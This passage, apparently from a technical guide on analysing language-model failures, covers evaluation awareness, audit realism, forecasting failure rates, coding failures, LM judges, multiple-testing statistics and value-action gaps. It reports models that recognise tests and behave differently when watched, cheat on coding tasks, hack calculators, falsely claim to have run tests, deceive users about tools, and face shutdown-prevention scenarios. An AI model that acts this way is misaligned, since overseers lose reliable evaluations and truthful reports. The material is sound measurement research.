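Reweighting assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in a real case of the same kind. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can break that assumption. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time when it believes a conversation is real and 0.2% when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 60% of test conversations and 5% of real ones, its failure rate will be 0.92% in the test and 1.91% in real use. The test understates the failure rate because it oversamples conversations in which the model is suspicious. A test can also overstate the rate, since a model might misbehave because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

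The simplest measurements count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such counts from 2025. In one study of scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports a rise from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of one large reinforcement learning run. These counts give a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

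Li and colleagues instead measured whether models can tell tests from real use when asked. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment, and asked twelve models up to five questions about each. A transcript's score was the share of answers that called it a test. They measured each model's performance by AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random deployment transcript, for which guessing would give 0.5. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and within each company's family the newest model did best.

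These measurements have their own biases. Li and colleagues had six models each judge real conversations involving all six. Every judge rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. A study that takes its real conversations mostly from one model could therefore rank the judges wrongly. The wording of the questions also matters, since using one fixed set for every model lowered the measured AUROC by as much as 0.08.

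A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act differently in one. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. But the size of the effect varies. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) made Petri's coding audits much more realistic and found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the tasks. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated slightly more often in the realistic version, though the error bars were wide.

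Kissane and colleagues measured realism by showing a judge two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which was the test. A judge that could not tell them apart would be wrong half the time. The judge was wrong in 4.6% of comparisons with ordinary Petri audits, and in 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

Using real materials helped little when the situation looked suspicious. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the judge was almost never fooled, even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate at which the judge was fooled to 15.0%, and adding the materials raised it only to 19.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes mistook real conversations, especially harmful ones, for tests. This makes suspicion a less reliable measure of realism, because an analyst who discards every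 case the model finds suspicious will also discard some of the most serious real requests.

Petri 2.0 addressed the same problem with more detailed seeds and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. The two changes cut the rate of stated evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. However, the realistic scenarios hid opportunities to misbehave among mundane material, and some models overlooked them. A lower score could therefore mean that the model did not notice the opportunity.

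### Tests made from real traffic

Williams and colleagues used real conversations rather than invented users. They took a random sample of conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. Automated graders then counted the failures. In these tests, the models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as in real use and far less often than in traditional tests.

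The method also forecasts failure rates, which the developer can check after release. Across three GPT-5-series models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For kinds of failure whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they caused trouble in the past.

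However, for GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate on average than assuming that every failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. It did better mainly where the rates changed a lot. Its worst miss was calculator hacking, which it predicted at 1.7 per 100,000 turns, about a twentieth of the actual rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that don't behave as they do in production. The method also tests only one response at a time, so it can miss failures that build up over a conversation.

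Outsiders don't have access to private logs, so Williams and colleagues tried the same procedure on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The predictions were weaker but still informative.

### Building the categories

After collecting failures, the analyst has to decide which ones are of the same kind. It is best to start by reading perhaps 100 cases and writing a free-form note on each, such as "agreed with the wrong date once the user got annoyed". This works better than starting from a ready-made list, which has no place for a failure that nobody expected. The analyst then groups similar notes and defines each group, with one example that clearly belongs and one that only just doesn't.

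A single list of categories soon runs into trouble. "Sycophancy", "medical errors" and "reward hacking" name a behaviour, a topic and a cause, and one flattering answer to a patient could be all three. The remedy is to code each failure separately for what went wrong, under which conditions, and at which stage of development it may have arisen. Here is a small invented set:

| Failure | What went wrong | Conditions | Stage to investigate |
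|---|---|---|---|
| Praises a business plan that loses money on every sale | Sycophancy | User has already quit their job | Preference labels |
| Drops a correct date | Sycophancy | User objects | Preference labels |
| Refuses to summarise the murder in a detective novel | Over-refusal | Violent words, harmless purpose | Reward model |
| Gives a dose in grams instead of milligrams | Factual error | Medical question in Spanish | Pretraining |
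| Skips a step in a calculation and gets it wrong | Factual error | User likes short answers | Later training |
| Claims that it ran tests which it never ran | False report of its own actions | Coding, test tool offline | Later training |
| Adds a comment to a translation | Unwanted comment | A program reads the output | Written rules |

Sorting the failures by what went wrong puts the two sycophancy cases together. In both, the user had something at stake, which may make sycophancy more likely. Two cases can't establish that, but the analyst can use them to decide what to collect next. The two factual errors have nothing in common except their category, so they probably need separate investigations.

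The last column is a guess until someone tests it, because different causes can produce the same failure. *A misalignment taxonomy*, a forum post, lists seven causes of misalignment, including mistakes by the people or models who grade responses, and a model learning to pursue something that only accompanied the goal during training. Either could produce the praise for the failing business plan, and the transcript wouldn't show which one did. Even with the post's definitions, readers disagreed with the author about whether one of the seven was a fault in the objective or in what the model learned from it.

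Two people should then apply the definitions to the same cases independently. Kappa, the measure of agreement described earlier, summarizes how well they agree, but the list of disagreements is more useful. Suppose the coders differ on 12 of 50 failures, and in nine of the 12 one coder wrote "factual error" and the other "sycophancy". They could add a rule that a wrong answer counts as sycophancy only if the model gave a better answer before the user objected, or gives one when the user's opinion is removed from the prompt. They should test the new rule on fresh cases, since they wrote it to settle the old ones.

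### Published breakdowns

Researchers have sorted failures along all of these axes. An influential early example, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), grouped problems by whether they arose in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. It remains a good checklist of where to look for causes. But it classifies problems with a training method, and an analyst who has only a bad response can't tell from it which stage caused the failure.

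In OpenAI's forecasting study, Williams and colleagues sort failures by what went wrong. They track 20 kinds in two classes: content the model should not produce, such as sexual material, and misaligned actions, such as deceiving a user about its tools. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only the first class, so its results would never show deception about tools, however common it became. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) adds four kinds of failure in models that act on their own: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. These are case studies, which can show that a category is needed but don't estimate how common its failures are.

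*Are Aligned Large Language Models Still Misaligned?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) uses a much finer set of categories, with 14 safety, 56 value and 42 cultural domains. Most of the 112 domains are topics, such as privacy violation, honesty or festivals, so they describe the circumstances of a failure more than the kind of failure. The dataset pairs prompts with one response that satisfies all three dimensions and one that violates at least one.

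The paper's main finding, that models tuned for a single dimension do badly when a response has to satisfy several, is only partly supported by its figures. Its alignment score combines the share of bad outputs that automated checks caught with the share of good outputs they left alone. On cases that combined safety and value problems, a general-purpose model called TrinityX scored 82.0%, while a version tuned only for safety scored 63.7%. The safety-tuned version scored about the same, 63.4%, on cases that involved safety alone. Narrow tuning therefore went with lower scores in both settings, and there is little sign that combining the dimensions caused the drop.

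Another reason for caution is that small language models assigned the domains and judged which responses were aligned. Naseem and colleagues compared the domain labels with people's on 300 samples, where the labelling model was 81.6% accurate and the people 84.6%, but they ran the benchmark without human review. They also took their measures from research on validating automated checkers, so it's hard to tell how much of a low score is due to the model being tested and how much to the checks. The paper gives the size of the dataset as 382,424 samples in one place and 24,499 in another.

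A much smaller scheme is more informative. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model is given a user's preferences, such as a liking for short answers, in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*. They took the questions that each model answered correctly without a preference and asked them again with one. The breakage rate is the share of answers that became wrong, the alignment failure rate is the share that ignored the preference, and the robustness error is the share that did either or both. For example, if 8 of 100 answers become wrong and 6 ignore the preference, including 2 that do both, the robustness error is 12%.

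GPT-4.1 had a breakage rate of 5%, and the much smaller Mistral-7B had 26%. Janus, a version of Mistral-7B tuned on preferences, ignored the user's preference 16% of the time and had a robustness error of 34%. When Okite and colleagues added irrelevant preferences to the relevant one, models ignored the relevant one much more often, but the breakage rate stayed about the same for nearly all of them. A single score for personalisation would have blurred this difference, which is a good reason to keep the two kinds of failure in separate categories.

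The preference may not cause all of the breakage. The breakage rate covers only questions the model first answered correctly, and some of those answers will have been lucky. Asking the questions again with a trivial change of wording, but without the preference, would show how many answers break anyway.

### Clustering and judging with models

Analysts often use software for part of the sorting because nobody can read a million conversations. In a common approach, a language model writes a short note on each failure. Software then converts each note into a list of numbers, so that similar notes get similar numbers, and groups the notes that are closest together. Another model names each group. The groups tend to reflect the largest differences between the notes, which are often differences in topic. A group named "cooking problems" may therefore mix different kinds of failure, such as a wrong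 temperature, a needless refusal and a flattering review of a user's soup.

Removing near-duplicates before clustering keeps one widely copied prompt from forming its own cluster. To check a cluster, the analyst can give a person its name and definition, along with shuffled cases from inside and outside it. If the person can't pick out the cluster's members, the name doesn't describe them.

LM judges, the language models that label or score responses, need checking against human-coded cases too. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 Bloom transcripts by hand and compared their labels with the scores of 11 judges. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, where 1 means that the judge and the people ranked the transcripts in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was next at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% range for the top figure is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. Even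 this range is somewhat optimistic, because Gupta and colleagues had refined the instructions using these two models' mistakes and then reported the best of 11 judges. The transcripts also covered 12 behaviours, so there were only three or four for each.

Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy, but it can mislead because a judge with a fixed bias would also score consistently. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score the same transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4's scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied a good deal.

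Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, searched for such biases automatically. They started with pairs in which one answer was correct, had a model rewrite the wrong answer to add a feature such as novelty, and checked whether the judge now chose it more often. One judge, LLaMA-3.1-8B, chose the wrong answer 41.7% of the time before the rewrites and 52.5% after. They also used this method to build a harder test, on which four of five strong models did no better than chance. These error rates don't carry over to ordinary cases, because the answers were designed to fool judges, but the biases they found give an analyst a list of features to vary when testing a judge.

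Rare failures cause the most trouble. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are failures, and a judge catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the acceptable responses. It will flag 90 real failures and 198 false ones, so the apparent failure rate is 2.88% instead of 1%, and fewer than a third of the flags are right. If the analyst knows how often the judge makes each mistake, there is a correction:

true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

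With these numbers, the corrected failure rate is (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 1%. But a small error in the estimated false alarm rate can make the result impossible. An estimate of 3% instead of 2% would give a negative failure rate. When failures are this rare, it's safer for people to read the flagged cases, along with a random sample of the unflagged ones to look for failures the judge missed.

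Comparing two models with the same judge is easier, as long as the judge makes the same mistakes on both. Williams and colleagues relied on this assumption when they froze their graders before a release and used them again afterwards. It can fail if the judge gives higher scores to one model's writing style.

### Slices that fail only by chance

Once every case has labels for topic, language and type of failure, a computer can check thousands of slices in a few minutes. Petri, with over 170 seeds and 38 dimensions, has more than 6,000 seed-dimension combinations. The usual test calculates a p-value, the probability of a failure rate at least this high if the slice were no worse than the rest. Analysts often treat any p-value under 0.05 as a finding. With 200 ordinary slices, that rule would produce about ten false findings.

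The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of slices. With 200 slices, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00025. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it discards many real ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows some false findings in order to keep more real ones. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank k a limit of (k / number of slices) × q, where q is the share of false findings that the analyst will tolerate on average. It then finds the highest-ranked p-value that is at or below its limit, and keeps every slice from rank 1 up to that rank.

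For 200 slices and a q of 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020, 0.0025 and so on. If the five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0012, 0.0019 and 0.0040, and no larger p-value meets its threshold, the procedure keeps the first four slices. A Bonferroni correction at the 5% level would keep only the first.

Neither method works unless the analyst also counts the slices that looked fine. The search by Lai and colleagues has a similar weakness, because they kept any proposed bias that raised the judge's error rate on the test set even slightly. A rewrite with no real effect would meet that criterion about half the time, so some of the 48 biases they list for one small model are probably noise, although the average increase in error rate suggests that many are real.

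The most convincing check is to search for bad slices in one half of the cases and test only the few suspects on the other half. Their failure rates will usually be lower the second time, because the search favors slices whose rates were raised partly by chance. Suppose a slice that failed 20% of the time in the first half fails in 12 of 200 cases in the second, or 6%, compared with 2% elsewhere. If the slice were no worse than the rest, 12 or more failures would occur less than once in 1,000 such samples. The slice is a real problem, but the analyst should report its failure rate as 6% rather than 20%.

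## Comparing the values a model states with what it does

A value-action gap is a mismatch between the values a model states and its revealed values, which are the priorities an analyst infers from what it does in concrete situations. An analyst can judge each of the failures described so far from a single response, but must compare two sets of answers to find this gap. Economists and psychologists have long compared what people say they prefer with what they choose, and the two often differ. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applied the same distinction to language models.

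### From two sets of answers to one number

The analyst asks the model to choose between pairs of values from a list, with questions such as "Which is more important to uphold, privacy or truthfulness?" Counting how often the model chooses each value gives a stated ranking. The analyst then describes situations in which the same values conflict, and either offers the model a choice of actions or has it write a response. If the model reports a colleague's lie even though this compromises the colleague's privacy, the analyst records a choice of truthfulness over privacy. Counting these choices across many situations gives a revealed ranking.

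Spearman's correlation measures how closely the two rankings agree. When no two values share a rank, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values. A result of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Here is an invented example with five values:

| Value | Stated rank | Revealed rank | Squared difference |
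|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Privacy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Care | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Justice | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Creativity | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Even a correlation this high could be due to chance. Of the 120 ways to order five values, 8 give 0.8 or higher, so a model that chose at random would do as well about 7% of the time. With 16 values, chance becomes an unlikely explanation once the correlation reaches about 0.5 or −0.5.

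### Choosing between written options

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this procedure in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* with 16 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Their method is called LitmusValues. To get the stated rankings, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 questions, covering every pair of values in both orders and five wordings. To get the revealed rankings, they built AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system has to choose between two actions. In one dilemma, the system finds that another AI has been manipulating its medical results, but exposing the manipulation would halt trials that are helping terminal patients.

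Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labelled the values behind each action. A choice counts as a win for every value behind the chosen action and a loss for every value behind the other. Chiu and colleagues used these wins and losses to rank the values with Elo ratings, as in chess.

The correlation between stated and revealed rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Chiu and colleagues conclude that asking a model about its values doesn't effectively predict its choices in risky situations. However, the negative signs are weak evidence that the rankings are inversely related, because two unrelated rankings would give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.318 nearly a quarter of the time. Privacy alone lowers each correlation by 6 × 169 / 4,080, or about 0.25, because both models ranked it 14th when asked about it and 1st in the dilemmas, a difference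 of 13 places.

The scoring can also credit a value for choices the model made because of a different value. Suppose a model takes the truthful action wherever there is one and otherwise chooses at random. Suppose also that 100 dilemmas involve respect, which is on the same side as truthfulness in 60 and on the opposite side in 10, while truthfulness plays no part in the other 30. The model will choose the action that favours respect in about 75 of the 100, so respect would get a high rank even though the model gave it no weight.

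*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) covered far more values and settings. It used 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory groups them into ten basic values such as security, power and benevolence. It placed each value in 132 settings, combining 12 countries with 11 topics such as work, health and religion. It prompted seven models to state whether they agreed with the value in each setting, then to choose between an action that expressed it and one that rejected it. The 14,784 generated actions gave 7,392 comparisons per model.

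Shen and colleagues report low alignment rates, from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. But in the same data, GPT-4o-mini's statement and action conflicted in only 15.5% of comparisons, and no model exceeded 19.2%. Both results are correct, because the alignment rate is an F1 score that treats rejecting a value as the case of interest:

F1 = 2 × rejected both times / (2 × rejected both times + mismatches)

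The table below shows GPT-4o-mini's results. The paper reports the counts for the two kinds of mismatch, and the other two counts are approximations calculated from the F1 score.

| | Chose the action for the value | Chose the action against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the value | about 5,508 | 415 |
| Disagreed with the value | 729 | about 740 |

The F1 score is 1,480 / (1,480 + 1,144), or 0.56. It ignores the 5,508 cases in which the model endorsed a value and acted on it. One reason to discount these cases is that models endorse most values, so their statements and actions would often match by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o-mini's actions therefore agree moderately with its statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo's low score comes almost entirely from the 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches in which it rejected a value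 and then chose the action that expressed it.

Some mismatches may also come from how the actions express the values. In a setting about work in India, a model rejected "social power" but chose an action in which someone makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. A person could prefer that action because it describes competent management, without caring about dominance. When people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 actions, they rated 88% correct. The remaining 12% is not much smaller than the mismatch rates of 14% to 19%.

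### Writing advice, with and without reasoning

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, had models write advice because users rarely ask a chatbot to pick between two prepared actions. Their framework, VALDI, contains 4,941 situations in which a person seeks advice. For each one, the model first states whether the advice should encourage each of Schwartz's ten values, discourage it or stay neutral. It then writes the advice twice, once immediately and once after four steps of written reasoning. Two OpenAI models label the values that the advice encourages or discourages.

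Rakshit and colleagues measured agreement by averaging the F1 scores for the three labels. On a shared set of 500 situations, the results were:

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Random labels would score about 0.3. The gap persisted when the models reasoned first, and grew slightly for three of the four. Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", meaning reasoning that looks principled but doesn't carry over into the response.

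The scoring probably overstates the problem. It treats a value that the advice never mentions as neutral, so if a model states that it would encourage five values and its two paragraphs of advice cover only three, it gets two mismatches without contradicting itself. The model also wrote the advice without access to its earlier statements. And the automated labels agree less with human labels (kappa of about 0.62) than two people agree with each other (0.75 to 0.81).

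Rakshit and colleagues also looked for values that appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice. The advice often left out stimulation, power and achievement, but usually kept security and universalism. The researchers suggest that later training may have taught the model to leave out less socially acceptable considerations. But good deliberation also rules out some considerations. If a model concludes in its reasoning that a user's wish for status shouldn't matter, it has good reason to leave status out of the advice. The written reasoning may also omit whatever actually shaped the response, so relying on it is a further problem.

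To close the gap, they built VIVALDI, a group of models that extracts the values in a draft, compares them with the stated ones, plans corrections and rewrites the text. For GPT-4o, two rounds of rewriting raised the score from 0.451 to 0.577 when applied to the advice, but only from 0.432 to 0.444 when applied to the reasoning. Correcting the reasoning first and then the advice where necessary gave a score of 0.521.

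The same labelling process guided the rewriting and scored the result, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the advice to that process. As a partial check, blind human raters compared the rewritten advice with the original. Excluding ties, they found the rewritten advice closer to the stated values in 65–68% of comparisons, against 57–60% when only the reasoning was rewritten and 71–72% for the combined method. Each version had at most 60 comparisons, so the result for rewriting the reasoning could be due to chance. The raters judged consistency with the stated values, not whether the new advice was better for the user.

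### When a model can answer "it depends"

Every study of this kind depends on its elicitation protocol, the question format and answer options used to obtain the model's preferences. A forced choice makes a model pick an option even when it has no preference, and that pick counts as much as a strong preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters with 24 models, using the 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas from LitmusValues. In an expanded version of the questions, models could also answer that the options were equal or that the choice depended on the situation.

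| General questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Expanded | Forced | Markedly higher, about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models |

The first change helps because it removes answers that carry little information. Models chose a neutral option in at least 48% of the general comparisons, and some did so almost every time. Mahajan and colleagues discarded these answers and ranked the values by how often each one won in the remaining comparisons.

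This can reverse a ranking, as an invented example shows. In their design, each value appears in 150 general comparisons. Suppose the model has a real preference in 50 of them, and its forced answers to the other 100 reflect only a bias, perhaps towards the more familiar word.

| Value | Wins in 50 firm answers | Wins in 100 habitual answers | Forced win rate | Win rate without neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
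| Privacy | 40 | 30 | 47% | 80% |
| Creativity | 25 | 60 | 57% | 50% |

The model ranks creativity above privacy when it answers the forced questions, but ranks privacy first when it answers the expanded ones. If the dilemmas bring out the model's firm preferences, the ranking from the expanded questions will match its choices better.

Discarding neutral answers can also distort a ranking. A value that wins 3 comparisons and gets a neutral answer in the other 147 would have a win rate of 100% and rank above a value that wins 120 comparisons and loses the other 30. Counting each neutral answer as half a win would give win rates of 51% and 80%, which is a fairer summary. Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers because keeping them would produce many ties, but Spearman's correlation can handle ties if tied values share their average rank.

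Discarding neutral answers did more damage in the dilemmas. Some Mistral models answered neutrally in nearly all of them, and Mahajan and colleagues excluded models whose neutrality rate was above 99%. For a model just below that limit, about 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas would remain for ranking 16 values. Those dilemmas are also unlikely to be typical, because a model is most likely to choose an action when the facts make it clearly better, and such cases reveal little about the model's priorities. Its choices could then show no correlation with its stated ranking even if it followed that ranking in every close case. A result near zero under this protocol means that too few informative choices were left to compare.

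Forcing a model to choose is easier to defend in the dilemmas than in the general questions. "It depends" is often the best answer to whether privacy matters more than truthfulness, but an AI system that has to submit a report must write something. But a real system might be able to ask a person for guidance, and neither protocol includes that option.

Mahajan and colleagues highlight one model's increase from 0.2 to 0.7, but other models gained by different amounts. Some of the improvement could also come from the wording of the questions. Chiu and colleagues asked which value a model leaned towards or acted on in practice, while the expanded questions asked which should generally take priority when the two conflict. If the forced questions kept the original wording, the comparison changed both the wording and the answer options.

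The answer options can also affect which values a model reveals. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu et al., 2025) studied generated value conflicts. According to Mahajan and colleagues, the paper found that models moved from "protective" values towards "personal" ones when they were no longer limited to two choices.

### How consistent are people?

A low correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how a person would score on the same test. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin et al., 2026) measured this with VALACT-15K, a set of 15,000 multiple-choice questions about 3,000 situations from Reddit. Each question offers four actions that express different Schwartz values. Ten models answered the questions, and 55 Americans each answered a small sample of them. Both groups also completed a standard questionnaire, rating how similar they were to each of the 40 people it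 describes.

The Pearson correlation between questionnaire and choices was 0.41 among the 47 people who passed the attention checks and 0.32 for the models. Pearson correlations compare the sizes of the scores instead of their ranks. Both correlations are modest, and the difference doesn't establish that people are more consistent than models. With only ten values, a measured correlation of 0.41 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8.

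The two figures also appear to compare group averages, which can hide consistent individuals. Someone who rates tradition more highly than most people might also choose it more often than most, even if everyone chooses it rarely. An analyst would need to compare individuals to see this.

People's choices also contain noise. When Huang and colleagues repeated five questions with the options in a different order, participants gave the same answer 69.4% of the time. Noise in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero:

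measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If the two measurements have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, even a perfect relationship will appear as a correlation of about 0.65. An analyst should therefore repeat both measurements before deciding that a gap is large.

In VALACT-15K, every pair of models had a correlation of at least 0.99 in how often they chose each value, and the average model matched the average person just as closely. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training has made models' values alike, but the answer options may also be responsible. In one situation, a separated parent is upset that their three-year-old will meet the other parent's new partner. One option is to use their position as a parent to insist on being consulted, and another is to propose a meeting about their earlier agreement. Most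 people would probably recommend the meeting, whatever they think about power in general.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, criticise Shen and colleagues for having no human baseline, and provide one for a different gap, between estimates and decisions. In an earlier experiment, 929 American adults had played attackers who estimated which of two targets had new security measures, then decided whether to attack one. Given the same task, GPT-4.1 almost always attacked the target it considered most likely to be protected, while people did so less often. Training the model on a small sample of the human responses substantially reduced this tendency.

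This result concerns beliefs about facts, not values, and attacking a protected target could make sense if that target were worth more. But it shows that a gap in a model's answers can be much larger than the gap in people's answers, and that a small amount of training can change the model's gap.

### Giving a model its own ranking

Mahajan and colleagues tested whether reminding models of their values makes them more consistent in complicated situations. They put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt, with a definition of each value and an instruction always to favour the higher-ranked one. A few small models, including Ministral-3B and Gemma-3-4B, became modestly more consistent, but many others became less so, and the Claude models consistently did worse. They see this as extending a trend in Liu and colleagues' results, which showed improvements of about 23% with three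 values but only about 4% with six.

One possible explanation is that a ranking of 16 values is difficult to apply. The model has to identify the values behind each action and then compare the highest-ranked value on each side. But even a model that followed the ranking perfectly might not produce a correlation of 1. The highest-ranked value present decides the dilemma, and every other value on its side also gets a win, so a value ranked tenth could rise to the top of the revealed ranking because it often appears beside the first. Steering might therefore fail on this measure even when the model follows the instruction.

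A simpler instruction worked much better. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone governed by a single supreme value. They tested each of Schwartz's ten values on both models, and the chosen value came first in all 20 tests. It was already first in two, but in others it rose from last place, as hedonism did for GPT-5.2 and power for Qwen3-Max. Models can evidently prioritize a value when the instruction is clear, but the result doesn't show that they could balance several values in the same way.

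Huang and colleagues found that models did slightly worse when asked to take on a value than when asked only to recognise it. Four models identified the action that expressed a given value 88.7% of the time on average. When they were told to answer as a person who strongly held that value, the largest drop was 6.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the value was achievement.

### What a gap could mean

There are at least four explanations for a gap, and more than one may apply to the same model.

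| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model has values but fails to act on them | Both rankings are stable, and reminders or reflection bring its choices closer to its statements |
| Its statements are learned text, not reports about itself | Training can change its statements without changing its choices |
| It has no stable ranking | Small changes in wording or irrelevant details reverse its choices |
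| The test created the gap | The gap shrinks when both halves use the same definitions, answer options and level of detail |

The evidence that models hold values they fail to act on is weak so far. Reasoning before the response didn't close the gap between stated values and behavior in VALDI, and reminders didn't work reliably in the LitmusValues dilemmas. But both tests had flaws that could hide an improvement. A better test would show the model its stated values alongside its response, ask whether they conflict, and check whether the model corrects real conflicts and leaves consistent responses alone.

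Stated values look less stable than choices, as one would expect if the statements were learned text. In VALACT-15K, rewording the prompt changed questionnaire scores by an average of 9.3% and choices by 2.5%. Chiu and colleagues also found that choices were more consistent across five contexts than statements were across five wordings, although changing the context is a different test from changing the wording.

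The correlation of 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B shows that a model's statements and choices can be related, but it doesn't show that the statements came from self-knowledge, because the model may have learned both from the same text. An analyst could test for self-knowledge by checking whether a model's statements predict its own choices better than another model's statements do. VALACT-15K is poorly suited to this test because all ten models made nearly the same choices. The test would work better on models trained to have different priorities.

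Several results, including the many neutral answers, fit the idea that models have no fixed ranking of values. Chiu and colleagues found that, across ten models, justice ranked an average of 6.9 places higher when the outcome affected people than when it affected other AI systems. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found that asking a model to argue for or against a value moved its expression of that value in the requested direction in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. This second finding is weaker evidence because the models were following an instruction to take a side.

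When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues invited ten models to criticise each value, none of the models turned against self-direction or universalism on average. The models' choices may therefore reflect a few firm priorities and many that depend on the situation. Depending on the situation can be reasonable, since a good adviser might put privacy first when discussing a diary and safety first when discussing a threat. It is an error when the choice changes with a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options.

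The test itself probably creates at least part of the gap. This explanation has the most direct support, because changing only the answer options can change the correlation substantially. Some shifts that models share may also come from the scenarios. In Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' study, all ten models gave benevolence and tradition higher priority in the concrete conflicts than in the questionnaire, and nine gave conformity lower priority. The models came from several companies, so the way the conflicts were written is a plausible cause.

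An analyst can separate these explanations by presenting the same conflict in increasingly concrete forms. Chiu and colleagues describe an AI writing teacher that is told to grade only technique and finds, in a student's essay, a coded plea for help about life at home. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 reported it to a person, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. The analyst could first ask a model whether care generally outranks privacy, then whether teachers should report signs of danger at home, and finally present the essay, keeping the answer options and definitions the same throughout.

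If the model's answer changes when the grading instruction is added, the instruction may explain the choice better than a preference for privacy does. If the answer changes between two wordings of the same step, the ranking is unstable. If the answer stays the same at every step but the original test showed a gap, the test probably caused the gap.

The last step should be to observe what the model does, because choosing an option in a described dilemma is still a statement about what it would do. Chiu and colleagues found that revealed values helped to predict harmful behaviour on a separate test, HarmBench, so the choices have some predictive value outside the dilemmas. A stronger check would be to give the model a stack of essays and a tool for contacting staff, without mentioning values. The analyst would also have to make the task realistic, since a model may act differently if it recognises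 a test.

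## Finding out what the preference data rewards

An analyst who has found a systematic error, such as flattery or a gap between a model's statements and its choices, still has to find its source. The preference data is a convenient place to start because it exists before training begins. But each label records only which response won, not why, and a dataset may contain tens of thousands of pairs.

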